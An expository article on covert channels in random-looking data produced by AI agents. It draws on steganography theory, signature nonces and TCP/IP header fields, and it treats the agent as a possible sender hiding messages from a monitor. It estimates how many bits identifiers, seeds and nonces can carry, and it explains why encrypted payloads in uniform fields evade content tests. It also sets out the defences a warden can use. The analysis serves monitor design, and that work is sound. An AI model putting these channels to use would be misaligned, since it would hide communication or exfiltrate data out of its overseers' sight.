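# Covert channels in random-looking data produced by AI agents

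## Hidden messages, randomness and capacity

A covert channel is a path that carries information although nobody built it for that purpose, or although policy forbids it. Computer scientists have studied covert channels since the early 1970s, in shared computers, treaty-monitoring equipment, network protocols and digital images. AI agents are a new setting for them. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by running commands, calling web services and writing files. Much of what it writes is unreadable to a person, such as identifiers, cryptographic values and compressed archives. Such data can be called high-entropy artifacts, meaning output whose bits look random to anyone who does not know how they were produced. People or other models often review an agent's output, but they can learn little from an artifact that looks random, and an agent that could choose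 the bits could in principle encode a message in them.

A company might ask an agent to download last month's sales records, draw a random sample of 500 and send the sample to an outside auditor. This ordinary job produces four pieces of data that look random. The request to the sales database carries a 36-character identifier. The agent saves the records in a temporary file whose name ends in eight random letters and digits. A seed, the starting number of a pseudorandom generator, determines which 500 records go into the sample. The agent sends the sample as a zip file, whose bytes are unreadable until software unpacks them.

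It is unclear which component chose each bit of the identifier. The agent may have called a library that used the operating system's random generator, or the language model may have generated the 36 characters itself. The log would contain the same kind of string either way. The same uncertainty applies to the filename and the seed. The zip file is a slightly different case, because many different archives unpack to exactly the same records and some component had to choose one of them.

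### Covert channels and steganography

The term "covert channel" comes from Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. If the program passes the data to the program's owner, the customer will generally see no sign of it, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence.

Lampson listed several ways a program could leak data to its owner. It could write the data to a file that its owner can read. It could also create a temporary file, which no reasonable rule can forbid, and give its owner access, so that an owner who checks often enough can read the data before the program finishes and the file disappears. It could encode information in the bill for its services. Finally, it could vary its load on the machine so that another program running at the same time can detect the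 changes. This last channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding makes it reliable as long as the effect is not exactly zero.

Lampson reserved the word "covert" for paths "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine, and classed the bill separately as a legitimate channel. Later writers widened the term, and the definition given above covers the bill. An agent's request identifier resembles the bill in that the other side needs it, so it must be sent. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted format could reduce the leak through a bill to a few bits or tens of bits, but warned that eliminating it is much harder. The full remedy, which Lampson called masking, lets the customer determine everything that the program puts into the channel. Purchase orders work roughly this way, since the vendor publishes its prices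 and the buyer calculates the total. For customers who find masking too burdensome, Lampson suggested bounding the channel's capacity and accepting the remaining leak.

Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking data so that nobody notices the message exists. Encryption protects only the content, so an observer can still tell that a secret message was sent. The standard illustration of steganography is the prisoners' problem, a thought experiment that Gustavus Simmons published in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden agrees to carry their letters on condition that he can read all of them, and he may forge or change them. The prisoners therefore need letters that look innocent, can be authenticated and still carry the plan. Simmons called the hidden path a subliminal channel. The best-known example uses the nonce, a random number used once,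 in a digital signature.

A passive warden only reads messages, while an active warden may also alter them. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) describe how postal censors in the Second World War crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes deleted innocent sentences at random in case one carried a hidden message. Censors could treat a string of digits as suspicious because few honest letters contained one, but this rule doesn't work for agents because their honest traffic is full of such strings.

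### Entropy and the ceiling on a field

A field in which the sender may write any of N values can carry at most log₂ N bits, because the sender can distinguish at most N messages. A field that permits two values holds one bit. The ending of the temporary filename holds at most 41 bits, since eight characters from an alphabet of 36 letters and digits permit about 2.8 trillion combinations. A seed that may be any 32-bit number holds at most 32 bits. For the zip file, N is the number of archives that unpack to the same records, which is much harder to count. If everyone agreed on a canonical form, a single way of writing any given content, N would be one and the file's hidden capacity would be zero.

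The capacity of a request identifier is the easiest to calculate exactly, because the identifier usually follows a published format, the universally unique identifier (UUID). The current standard, *RFC 9562* (RFC Editor, 2024), sets the length of a UUID at 128 bits. In version 4, the random kind, four bits encode the version, two encode the variant, and the remaining 122 are random. One thousand such identifiers can therefore carry at most 122,000 bits, or about 15 kilobytes, enough for some 2,500 words of plain English. An agent that makes one request per second generates that many identifiers in about 17 minutes.

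Other versions leave less room, or leave it differently:

| UUID version | Where the bits come from | Free bits in each | Ceiling for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Random data | 122 | 122,000 bits (15 kilobytes) |
| 7 | A 48-bit timestamp, then random data | 74 | 74,000 bits (9 kilobytes) |
| 5 | A hash, or digital fingerprint, of a name | 0 for a given name | 0 for given names |
| 8 | Whatever the implementer decides | 122 | 122,000 bits (15 kilobytes) |

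Version 5 stands out because the same name in the same namespace must always give the same identifier, and anybody who knows the name can repeat the calculation. A sender who can choose the name, or how to spell it, still has some choice, so the standard's discussion of canonical names matters here. The RFC Editor warns database designers against using name-based identifiers, such as version 5, as primary keys, because names that look permanent can change, and recommends time-based ones instead. It also advises applications to treat UUIDs as opaque wherever they can. That advice is sensible, but it means that most software never looks at the bits where a message would be hidden.

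These figures are upper limits. An agent that has no influence over its identifiers can send nothing through their content, however wide the field, and a message needs a recipient who sees the identifiers and knows how to read them. log₂ N also measures only what the field can contain. Whether and when the agent makes a request can also carry information, much as the varying load on the machine does in Lampson's list.

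Nor does the ceiling take account of habit. The entropy of a value X measures how unpredictable it is, as the average number of bits needed to describe it:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

The sum runs over all possible values x, and P(x) is the probability of each. If all N values are equally likely, entropy equals log₂ N. Otherwise it is smaller. For example, programmers often choose 42 as a seed. Suppose that half of all honest seeds are 42 and the other half are spread evenly over the whole 32-bit range. The field still permits about four billion values, but the entropy of an honest seed is only about 17 bits. A sender who wants to avoid standing out therefore can't use the field's full capacity. If the sender used all 32 bits for messages, the seed would almost never be 42. A monitor who saw twenty seeds in a row without a 42 would have good reason to be suspicious, since honest seeds produce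 such a run only about one time in a million.

### Cachin's measure of detectability

The usual way to express that difference dates from a 1998 workshop paper, whose argument Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, set out at greater length. Cachin treats the warden's job as a statistical test between two explanations. Either the data follows the cover distribution P_C, the one that holds when nobody has hidden anything, or it follows the altered distribution P_S, which holds when somebody has. The relative entropy between the two measures how far apart they are:

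D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

Cachin calls a hiding scheme ε-secure against a passive warden if D is at most ε. If D is zero, the two distributions are identical and the scheme is perfectly secure, so the warden can do no better than guess whether there is a hidden message.

A warden can make two kinds of error, accusing an innocent sender or missing a hidden message. Cachin proves that ε limits how small both error rates can be at once. A warden who never accuses an innocent sender must miss at least a fraction 2^−ε of the hidden messages, which is half of them when ε is 1 and 93% when ε is 0.1.

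A small example shows how evidence builds up. Imagine artifacts that each contain one bit, which honest software sets to 1 half of the time. A careless sender's hidden messages push that to 60%. The relative entropy is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits

A single artifact gives the warden almost no evidence, but many together can expose a hiding scheme. Suppose the warden counts the ones in 100 artifacts, with a false-positive rate (the share of innocent streams wrongly flagged) of about 5%. The warden then misses the careless sender about 38% of the time. With 1,000 artifacts, the chance of a miss falls to roughly one in a million. Cachin uses Stein's lemma, a classical theorem, to show that the chance of a miss shrinks exponentially with the number of independent observations, at a rate that D determines.

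The classical theory assumes that the warden knows P_C, the distribution of innocent messages. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) makes this its first objection to the theory, arguing that no such distribution is available for the reasoning that a language model writes out, so the formula cannot be applied. The objection is weaker for identifiers, because the distribution of honest version-4 UUIDs is public knowledge. However, a known distribution also helps the sender.

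### Encrypted messages in uniform fields

Good encryption produces output that looks like uniformly random bits to anyone without the key. The output of a one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, is exactly uniform. A random field with no hidden message is also uniform, so replacing it with one-time pad output leaves P_S equal to P_C, and D is zero. An observer then gets no evidence of a hidden message, however many artifacts they examine. Randomness tests will detect plain text or a repeating pattern in the field, but a properly encrypted message passes them as often as real noise does.

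Cachin saw this consequence but thought it had little practical importance, since "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". A letter full of random characters would look suspicious in a prison. Cachin concluded that the theory's value depends on how well its model fits real data. The consequence does matter in practice for agents, because their wardens routinely allow the random characters that software needs to work.

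Hopper and colleagues asked how far the result extends beyond uniform fields and perfect ciphers. Their warden has limited computing time, as every real one does, and a hiding scheme counts as secure if no such warden can tell its output from innocent traffic with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography in this sense exists if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though practically all of modern cryptography relies on them. The "only if" half rests on the observation that a secure way to hide messages is also a way to encrypt them, and encryption already requires one-way functions. The "if" half covers any kind of traffic that is unpredictable enough, with just over one bit of unpredictability in each block. (The measure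 there is a stricter cousin of entropy that looks only at the likeliest value.)

So a universal content test could exist only if cryptography collapsed. The theorem does require the sender to be able to draw as many perfect, independent samples of innocent traffic as needed. A person writing letters cannot do that, and Hopper and colleagues expect that a real warden would exploit this flaw. Random identifiers meet the condition easily, because any computer can produce unlimited genuine samples.

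Active wardens, who can alter messages, do better than passive ones. The same paper shows that hidden messages can survive a warden who may make only limited changes, for instance to one bit in a hundred. The limit is necessary because a warden who replaces every message with a fresh sample of innocent traffic destroys whatever the original carried. A prison warden would have to invent the prisoners' letters to do this, but replacing a random identifier only requires drawing another random number, which takes almost no effort if no other record already depends on the old one.

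The 2026 formalisation proposes checking whether the recipient of a signal behaves as if it had learned something, instead of examining the signal's statistics. This remains possible even if the data is statistically perfect. It works only where the hidden message has consequences that a monitor can observe in time, which might not be the case for a stolen password that somebody uses six months later.

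### The square-root law

Hiding a message is harder in most data than in a uniformly random field, because nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, prose, or the filenames that people and programs pick by habit. A sender who hides something in such data imitates it imperfectly and leaves faint traces, which add up over a long stream. As a result, the amount that a sender can hide safely grows only in proportion to the square root of the space available, a limit that Ker (2010) describes as the square-root law in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*. With 100 times as many artifacts, the sender can hide 10 times as much.

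In the simplest version of the theorem, a stream has n independent bits, each of which is a 1 with probability p. The sender uses m of them for the message, which changes their probability of being a 1 slightly, to q. This shifts the expected number of ones by m(q − p). The count also varies by chance, typically by about √(np(1 − p)), which for p = 1/2 is 50 in a stream of 10,000 bits and 500 in a stream of a million. The longer stream has a hundred times as many bits but can hide a shift only ten times as large. Cachin's measure, relative entropy, gives the same square-root scaling. Averaged over the whole stream, the shift in probability per bit is proportional to m/n. Relative entropy grows roughly with the square of a small shift, so each bit contributes evidence in proportion to m²/n², and n bits together contribute evidence in proportion to m²/n. To keep the evidence from growing with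 the length of the stream, m can grow no faster than √n.

Ker states the result as two limits. If m grows faster than √n, the warden can eventually build a detector as accurate as desired. If m grows more slowly, the accuracy of every detector approaches that of guessing. An imperfect sender therefore has no fixed safe rate of hiding. If 1,000 filenames could safely carry 50 bits, 100,000 could carry about 500, a tenth as many per filename.

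The law has decent support. Experiments in 2004 suggested to Ker only that safe capacity grows more slowly than the available space. He conjectured the square root law in 2005 and first proved a version of it in 2006. A 2008 study by Ker and three colleagues found the same pattern in the performance of working image detectors. Independent bits are an artificial model, but *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the proof to data in which each element depends on the one before. Sender and recipient also need a shared secret key at least proportional in length to the message, or detection becomes easier than the law suggests. The warden must combine weak evidence from many artifacts into one verdict, and in 2010 Ker still listed how to do this well among the unsolved practical problems.

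Radio engineers have a parallel theory for transmissions hidden in background noise, and two papers from 2026 examine when its square-root law holds. According to *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026), the hidden message still scales with √n even if the warden uses every piece of physically obtainable side information to subtract the open part of the traffic before testing what is left. Better information for the warden changes only the constant in front of √n. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) lists ways in which the law fails. The most important one for monitoring occurs when the warden does not know the channel's statistics and must therefore accept as innocent any mixture of the behaviours that might be normal. If the sender's traffic fits inside that mixture, the hidden message can grow in direct proportion to the traffic.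 An agent's monitor would be in a similar position if nobody had established what honest filenames look like in the log.

A sender who matches the cover exactly is also exempt from the law. Filler and colleagues note that the capacity of a perfect scheme grows linearly, but they doubt that anyone will ever build one for complex data such as digital images, because neither side knows the source well enough. Their doubt is reasonable for photographs, but it doesn't apply to a version-4 UUID, whose honest distribution can be written in one line. A hundred thousand of these UUIDs can carry at most about 1.5 megabytes, and a sender who controls the bits can use nearly all of that for encrypted data without leaving a trace in the content. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) argues that agents who coordinate in secret can lower their detectability only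 by sending less. That is plausible for the messages, timings and tool actions the paper studies, but in a uniform field detectability is already zero at full throughput, so sending less would not lower it.

### Three questions for every case

Because content tests can fail completely, a monitor needs facts about where the data came from, specifically who picks the bits, what the honest distribution is, and what the warden can recompute or replace.

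In the sales job, if the operating system picked the identifier's bits and the agent had no influence over them, the identifier's content carries no message from the agent. Confirming this requires provenance, a trustworthy record of which component produced a value and from what inputs, because the identifier's characters don't show where they came from.

The honest distribution, which the data would follow if it carried no hidden message, depends on the artifact. A published standard sets it for an identifier. For a temporary filename it depends on the tool that usually generates such names, and for a seed it depends on the habits of whoever usually picks one. Text from a language model seems to be the hardest case, but a monitor who has the model and its recorded sampling seed (the number that drives its choice of each next word) can put an upper limit on how much the text could hide.

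Recomputing and replacing work better for some of the four than for others. Given the seed, the auditor can repeat the draw and confirm that it yields the same 500 records, but this doesn't show why the agent chose that seed. The platform can remove that doubt by supplying the seed itself. It can also replace the identifier before the request goes out and rename the temporary file. The zip file takes more work. The warden can unpack it and repack the records with a trusted tool, which removes any message in the packing but not in the records themselves.

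## Random numbers in digital signatures

Gustavus Simmons came to the prisoners' problem through arms control. At Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, he worked on equipment that would let the United States and the Soviet Union check each other's compliance with treaties. Each country would place sensors on the other's territory, and the sensors would send reports home over a link the host country controlled. The sensor's owner feared that the host would forge the sensor's reports, while the host feared that the sensor would also be used to spy. Ordinary encryption would have made spying harder to rule out, because the host could not have read the reports.

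*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the designers' compromise. The sensor encrypts each reading together with something its owner expects to see. The host holds a key that can decrypt reports but cannot create them. In Simmons's example, a 48-bit reading ends in 16 zeros, so a host who makes up a ciphertext has one chance in 65,536 of producing an acceptable report. The host decrypts every report before passing it on and confirms that it contains the agreed reading and nothing else.

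Simmons noticed that this check shows the host what a ciphertext decrypts to, but not whether other ciphertexts would decrypt to the same thing. If two of them do, the sensor can send the owner one bit by choosing between them, and a host who reads the report correctly will find nothing wrong with it. In this first version, each hidden bit reduced protection against forgery by one bit, so a scheme with r bits of authentication could carry l hidden bits and keep r − l bits of protection.

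Leaking even one bit per report could matter. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, traces the discovery of these channels to a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, so a sensor that leaked one bit per report could reveal its position in ten reports. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, in *The Newton Channel*, point out that such information could have helped the Soviet Union plan a first strike.

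Parts of this story are hard to confirm. Klaus Schmeh, writing on ScienceBlogs in 2018, could not work out how the original flaw operated. Simmons had written the detailed account some 20 years after the events, with illustrations based on notes he no longer understood. One of Schmeh's readers also objected that the SALT II treaty had not required any cut in Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh wondered whether Simmons had confused them with the later MX. The objection is weak evidence because the reader is anonymous and Schmeh gives no source for it, but Anderson and colleagues don't independently confirm the treaty history either, since they cite Simmons's own papers for it. The mathematics in the 1985 paper is valid regardless of which missile was involved. By Schmeh's account, the National Security Agency (NSA) thought the channel would be easy to prevent in practice, and the plan was dropped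 because of its cost.

### What the nonce is for

A digital signature lets anyone check who signed a message and whether it has changed since. The signer creates signatures with a private key and publishes a matching public key that others use to verify them. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as FIPS 186-5, sets the rules for the US government. Its best-known scheme is ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of an older scheme called DSA. NIST no longer approves DSA for new signatures, though verifiers may still use it to check old ones.

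An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers that depends on the message, the private key and a nonce. The signer must pick a new nonce for every signature, keep it secret and destroy it afterwards. The nonce masks the private key in the published pair, so anyone who learns a signature's nonce can calculate the key. According to *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026), attackers have also exploited nonces that were repeated, biased or only partly known.

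The scheme therefore needs a secret, uniformly random number, or nonce, chosen by the signer. These properties also suit a covert channel. A 256-bit curve has almost 2²⁵⁶ possible nonces, and each gives a different valid signature on the same message. By the log₂ N rule, the upper limit is just under 256 bits per signature. Honest nonces are uniform, so replacing them with an encrypted message leaves no statistical trace. Detection is harder for the warden here than with a random identifier, because the warden cannot see the nonce. Anderson and colleagues say that nobody can detect the hidden information in any given signature, even in principle.

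How much this matters for an AI agent depends on whether the agent controls the nonce. Standard signing libraries normally generate the nonce without the agent's input. But an agent that writes its own signing code, or can modify the library, may have full control over the nonce, and its signatures would still verify.

### From a couple of bits to a couple of hundred

The 1983 channel was too small to be much use outside treaty monitoring. Within a year, two new signature schemes made a larger one possible. In each, signing an l-bit message produced 3l bits, of which l carried the message, l protected it against forgery, and l did nothing. Simmons showed that the spare bits could carry a hidden message as long as the open one, with no loss of authentication. John Pollard broke one of the schemes in the week after Simmons presented his paper. The other, by Taher ElGamal, survived, and DSA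 later adopted much of its design. By 1998 Simmons put the potential capacity of the most popular schemes at a couple of hundred bits per signature.

The large channel required the sender to compromise the security of the signing key. A sender who wanted to protect the key had to use a much smaller channel, in which each extra bit doubled the computing work, so ten bits took about a thousand times the effort. Simmons asked whether any scheme offered a large channel without compromising the key. Anderson and colleagues found one in ElGamal's scheme, but its capacity equals the number of key bits the signer is willing to give up. They therefore accepted that a more careful version of Simmons's conjecture might still hold.

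Critics had claimed that DSA's design seemed to maximise covert capacity, which a senior NSA official denied at a conference in 1993. Anderson and colleagues sided with the official. With the numbers first suggested for DSA, ElGamal's scheme would have had an additional channel of about 352 bits, and would have exposed more than two thirds of each key to everyone. DSA avoids both problems because it works in a mathematical group whose size is a prime number. It still has the channel created by the signer's freedom to choose the nonce, as does ECDSA.

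### A warden who takes part

The warden can try to limit the sender's free choice by taking part in it. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) describes a protocol that does this. The sender gives the message to the warden, who passes it to the recipient. The sender must then convince the recipient that the message is authentic by answering questions that only the holder of the private key could answer. This is a zero-knowledge proof, meaning that it reveals nothing about the key.

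Each round begins when the sender sends a number that it is supposed to choose at random. The warden checks that the number has the right form, multiplies it by a truly random number of its own, and forwards the product. The recipient then sends a random question. The sender answers, and the warden verifies the answer, adjusts it to match the earlier change, and passes it on. The recipient can still check the answer, but the numbers it receives are random whatever the sender chose. They repeat this for several rounds, so that an impostor who gets lucky once will almost certainly fail later.

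The recipient could also hide a message to the sender in the questions. Desmedt prevents this with a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The recipient and the warden each choose random bits, and one of them commits to its bits before seeing the other's. The question that reaches the sender combines both sets, so neither party can control it alone.

The sender can still leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which makes the warden stop the protocol, and the recipient may notice. Desmedt does not count this as subliminal, because the warden sees it too and can act against the sender. The sender's public key could also hide information, but only a little, because the key stays the same for all messages. The protocol doesn't cover signals in timing or modulation. Desmedt refers to a separate remedy by Simmons for those.

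The warden has to be trusted not to help set up a channel, but it needs no further trust because it cannot forge the sender's messages. A host country could therefore act as warden for treaty sensors, and Desmedt suggests the same for banks in countries that forbid them to encrypt. The main protocol convinces only the recipient who takes part in it. For lasting signatures that third parties can check, Desmedt has the sender commit to one random number, the warden reply with another, and the sender use the product of the two. Desmedt admits that this version is less practical, and it also needs the warden to be online for every signature.

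In 2015 Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz developed a related idea, the cryptographic reverse firewall, which protects a user from a computer that may be leaking secrets. It sits between the computer and the network and re-randomises messages as they pass. It holds none of the user's keys, so the user need not trust it with secrets. The approach suits messages that an outsider can re-randomise without changing their meaning. Some forms of encryption allow this. In ElGamal encryption, for example, anyone with the public key can turn one ciphertext into another that decrypts to the same text.

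Modern signature schemes generally do not let a reverse firewall replace a signature with a fresh one. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (FIPS 204, 2024) specifies ML-DSA, a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST expects that nobody without the private key can produce a new valid signature, even on a message that the owner has already signed. This property protects users from forgers, but it also means that a warden must either take part in making the signature, as in Desmedt's scheme, or hold the key.

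### Nonces derived by rule

A simpler remedy is to remove the signer's choice of nonce. *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (Pornin, 2013), known as RFC 6979, calculates the nonce from the private key and a hash of the message, so signing the same message twice with the same key gives the same signature. EdDSA, a newer elliptic-curve scheme, has a similar rule built in. If the signer follows either rule, the nonce has no capacity to carry hidden data.

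Pornin had a different purpose, which was to help smartcards and other small devices that often lack a good source of randomness. Pornin notes in the RFC that automatic tests cannot reliably detect a poor source. A derived nonce doesn't need one, and developers can test the code by comparing its output with known answers.

The weakness for a warden is that nothing forces a signer to follow the rule. Verifiers don't need to be modified or to know how the signer made the nonce. That made the method easy to adopt, but it also means that verifiers accept signatures made with any other nonce. A verifier can't repeat the derivation, because that requires the private key, and the signer can't reveal the nonce as evidence without exposing the key.

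Bitcoin's developers wanted each transaction to have only one acceptable form, but a contributor to the Bitcoin-development mailing list's *Small update to BIP 62* discussion explained that a verifier cannot control how a signer makes a nonce unless the signer provides a very advanced zero-knowledge proof or commits in advance to one nonce for each public key. The contributor also recalled a smaller, unnamed cryptocurrency whose designers had relied on deterministic signing to stop participants from trying one signature after another to improve their odds of a reward, even though nothing forced participants to sign deterministically.

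Someone who holds the private key can run a complete check. If a company gives an agent a signing key and keeps a copy, an auditor can use the copy to sign each message again and compare the signatures bit for bit. Any mismatch shows that the agent's software departed from the rule or suffered a fault. But a second copy of the key gives thieves another target and makes it harder to prove later who signed what. The company might do better to keep the only copy in a separate signing service and have the agent submit messages to it.

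### Hardware faults and the two NIST standards

Removing randomness creates a different risk. Disturbing a chip while it is signing may produce a faulty signature. With deterministic signing, a correct and a faulty signature on the same message share a nonce, and comparing them can reveal the private key. Fresh randomness makes the two nonces differ. The attacker doesn't always need physical access to the device. Agents often run on shared cloud servers, and the IRTF, a research body for internet standards, warns that one customer on such a server can attack another with RowHammer, a software attack that flips bits in memory.

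The usual compromise is hedged signing, which derives the nonce from the key, the message and fresh random bits. The signature is as safe as a deterministic one even if the random generator fails. But when the generator works, repeated signatures of the same message differ, so comparing them can't be used to check for a covert channel. *Hedged ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures* (Preuß Mattsson, Thormarker and Ruohomaa, 2025) proposes adding hedging to both elliptic-curve schemes.

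FIPS 186-5 and FIPS 204 settle the trade-off between random and deterministic signing differently. FIPS 186-5 allows either a random or a derived nonce for ECDSA, and suggests the derived one for devices that lack good randomness. EdDSA is deterministic, though NIST may allow a randomised version in future. For both schemes, the standard warns of fault attacks, especially on embedded devices and smartcards. FIPS 204 makes hedged signing the default for ML-DSA, with 256 fresh random bits for each signature. Signers with no fresh randomness can still use the deterministic variant, but NIST advises against it where fault or other physical attacks are a concern and there is no other protection. NIST considers even a weak random generator better than none. NIST (2024) lists the move from deterministic to hedged signing among its changes to the scheme on which ML-DSA is based.

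Later publications have mostly supported the hedged default. In *Security Considerations for ML-DSA*, a draft from March 2026, Connolly sees "no reason to prefer deterministic signing". However, Krahmer, Pessl, Land and Güneysu found fault attacks that also work on the hedged variant, in a 2024 paper reviewed in eShard's *Hedged Dilithium Dis-Faulting*. NIST has announced corrections to both standards and describes those to FIPS 204 as minor.

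Connolly's advice is sound against outside attackers, but deterministic signing has one advantage against a signer who leaks on purpose, because an auditor with the key can reproduce every signature. With hedged signing, the auditor also needs the 256 random bits. Even then, a match would show only that the signature follows from those bits, which a dishonest signer could have chosen.

A separate signing device can avoid most of this conflict. As Connolly describes, an application can reduce a message to a 64-byte digest and send only that to a hardware security module, a protected device that holds the key. The module draws its own random bits and returns the signature. An agent in the application's place would have no control over the nonce, and the signature would keep its protection against faults. But if the agent can request 1,000 signatures on one message and forward whichever it likes,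 its choice can carry up to about 10 bits. The operator can prevent this by limiting the module to one signature per message, or by having the module send the signature directly to its destination.

### Why a unique valid output leaves no choice

Deterministic signing fails as a public check because many valid signatures exist and the rule only selects one. A scheme with only one valid output would not depend on the signer's honesty. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) proved a theorem of this kind for encryption with a shared key in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*. They imagine that an intelligence agency has secretly replaced the encryption code on people's computers. The new code has access to the user's key and is designed to leak it through the ciphertexts, which the recipient must still be able to decrypt normally.

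Their test gives the agency ciphertexts from either the honest or the replaced code and asks it to tell which. The agency's advantage is

Adv = 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for certainty. If the agency can't even recognise its own code's output, it can't extract a key from it. Bellare and colleagues show that common schemes which draw fresh randomness for each message fail this test badly, and that users cannot detect the substitution from the ciphertexts even if they know their own keys. About seven bits of randomness per message are enough for the attack to work.

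A scheme has unique ciphertexts if, for any given key, message, accompanying data and state of the receiver, at most one ciphertext decrypts to that message. For such schemes the advantage is exactly zero. The honest ciphertext decrypts to the message, and the replaced code's ciphertext must also do so, or the recipient would notice. Since only one ciphertext decrypts to the message, the two are identical. This holds however much computing power the agency has, and even though its code knows the key. Ordinary proofs of encryption security do not help here because they assume that the attacker does not know the key.

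The sender and receiver must keep some state, such as a message counter. Otherwise identical messages would produce identical ciphertexts, and an eavesdropper would learn that the sender had repeated a message. Bellare and colleagues show how to convert any scheme that takes a nonce, including the widely used GCM, into one with unique ciphertexts.

A signature scheme is deterministic if signing involves no random choice, and unique if each message has only one valid signature. A deterministic scheme need not be unique. RSA, an older scheme that NIST still approves, is deterministic with the padding called PKCS #1 v1.5. It is also unique if the key is properly formed and the verifier compares the whole padded message exactly. RSA's other approved padding, PSS, adds a random value that can be as long as the hash, which is 256 bits with the common SHA-256.

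| Scheme | Fresh random bits under the rules | Valid signatures for one message | Who can check that the signer followed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, random nonce (256-bit curve) | About 256 | About 2²⁵⁶ | Nobody |
| ECDSA, derived nonce (256-bit curve) | None | About 2²⁵⁶ | A holder of the private key |
| EdDSA (Ed25519) | None | About 2²⁵² | A holder of the private key |
| ML-DSA, hedged | 256 | Very many | A holder of the private key and the random bits, who still cannot tell how the signer chose the bits |
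| RSA with PKCS #1 v1.5 padding | None | One | Anyone with the public key |

RSA with this padding suits a warden who has only the public key, but a large quantum computer could break it, so NIST has been standardising replacements such as ML-DSA.

The theorem for encryption holds only if the replaced code's ciphertexts always decrypt correctly, an assumption that Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015) object to in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*. If the code is allowed to fail very rarely, the agency can make it fail on a signal that only the agency knows, and no scheme passes the original test. A user might well blame the network for one failed message. Degabriele and colleagues recover the positive result in a revised model that allows for such failures.

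Bellare and colleagues note that their result covers the ciphertext but not the rest of the protocol, which may send other random values, such as a nonce when two computers first agree on a key. It doesn't cover timing either, so code that can produce only one ciphertext for each message can still leak the key by varying the delay between ciphertexts.

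## Identifiers and names in network traffic

A warden can see the numbers that computers attach to network traffic, unlike the nonce inside a signature. Data crosses the internet in packets, and each packet begins with headers, which are blocks of fields that specify where the packet is going and how other machines should handle it. Some of these fields hold numbers that look random. By 2005 several programs hid data in them, and many people believed this was easy to do.

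*Embedding Covert Channels into TCP/IP* (Murdoch and Lewis, 2005) tested that belief by working out from the source code of Linux and OpenBSD how real machines fill the fields. Its passive warden sees every packet that leaves a network and knows which operating system each machine runs. The sender might be an intruder who had a few minutes alone with a computer and installed a program to record keystrokes and send out passwords unnoticed. An active warden could remove most of the hidden data by rewriting the headers, but that may take a router with a lot of memory, can slow the network, and might alert users that somebody suspects them.

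### What the fields are for

The IP identifier has 16 bits. A network may split a large packet into fragments, and the receiving machine uses the identifier to work out which fragments belong together. Packets in transit at the same time therefore need different identifiers. The values should also be hard to predict, because predictable ones let an attacker probe a machine without contacting it directly.

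The protocol TCP turns separate packets into a reliable stream by numbering every byte. Each side of a new connection picks a 32-bit initial sequence number to start from. This number has to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess it might be able to forge packets. It should also avoid the numbers used in earlier connections between the same two machines, or a late packet from an old connection could end up in a new one.

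The TCP timestamp lets a machine measure round-trip time by recording the sender's clock, which ticks between once and a thousand times a second. The timestamp is predictable except for its lowest bit, which looks random because it depends on the exact tick at which the packet leaves.

Other header fields have room for hidden data, but their normal values aren't random enough to disguise it. For example, one eight-bit field once specified for routers the quality of service a packet needed. Almost every operating system now leaves this field at zero by default, so even a single packet with another value looks odd.

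### How operating systems fill them

Older versions of Linux took the IP identifier from a single counter. Linux 2.4 introduced a separate counter per destination for packets that a network might split. OpenBSD used a scrambled sequence that did not repeat under the same key, and it changed the key every three minutes or 30,000 identifiers, whichever came first. It also flipped the top bit at each change so that new identifiers could not collide with recent ones.

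Initial sequence numbers had more structure. Linux 2.2 to 2.6 hashed the addresses and port numbers of both machines together with a secret, replaced the top eight bits with a counter that went up every five minutes, and added the time in microseconds. OpenBSD divided the 32 bits into four parts. The top bit flipped every two hours or 30,000 connections, the next 15 bits never repeated between flips, one bit was always zero, and the last 15 were random. Less than half of OpenBSD's field was therefore freely random, although a person would see no pattern in a list of these numbers.

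Murdoch and Lewis turned the regularities into tests. For some of them, the chance that random data would pass is easy to state:

| Field | System | Regularity in honest traffic | Chance that random data passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP identifier | Linux before 2.4 | Rises in sequence across all destinations | 1 in 65,536 after two packets |
| IP identifier | Linux 2.4 and later | Rises in sequence for each destination | 1 in 65,536 after two suitable packets to one destination |
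| IP identifier | OpenBSD | Top bit changes only with the key | Halves with each packet after the first |
| Initial sequence number | Linux 2.2 | Top byte follows the clock in five-minute steps | 1 in 256 after one connection |
| Initial sequence number | Linux 2.6 | Top byte counts five-minute steps since start-up | 1 in 256 after two connections |
| Initial sequence number | OpenBSD | One bit is always zero | Halves with each connection |

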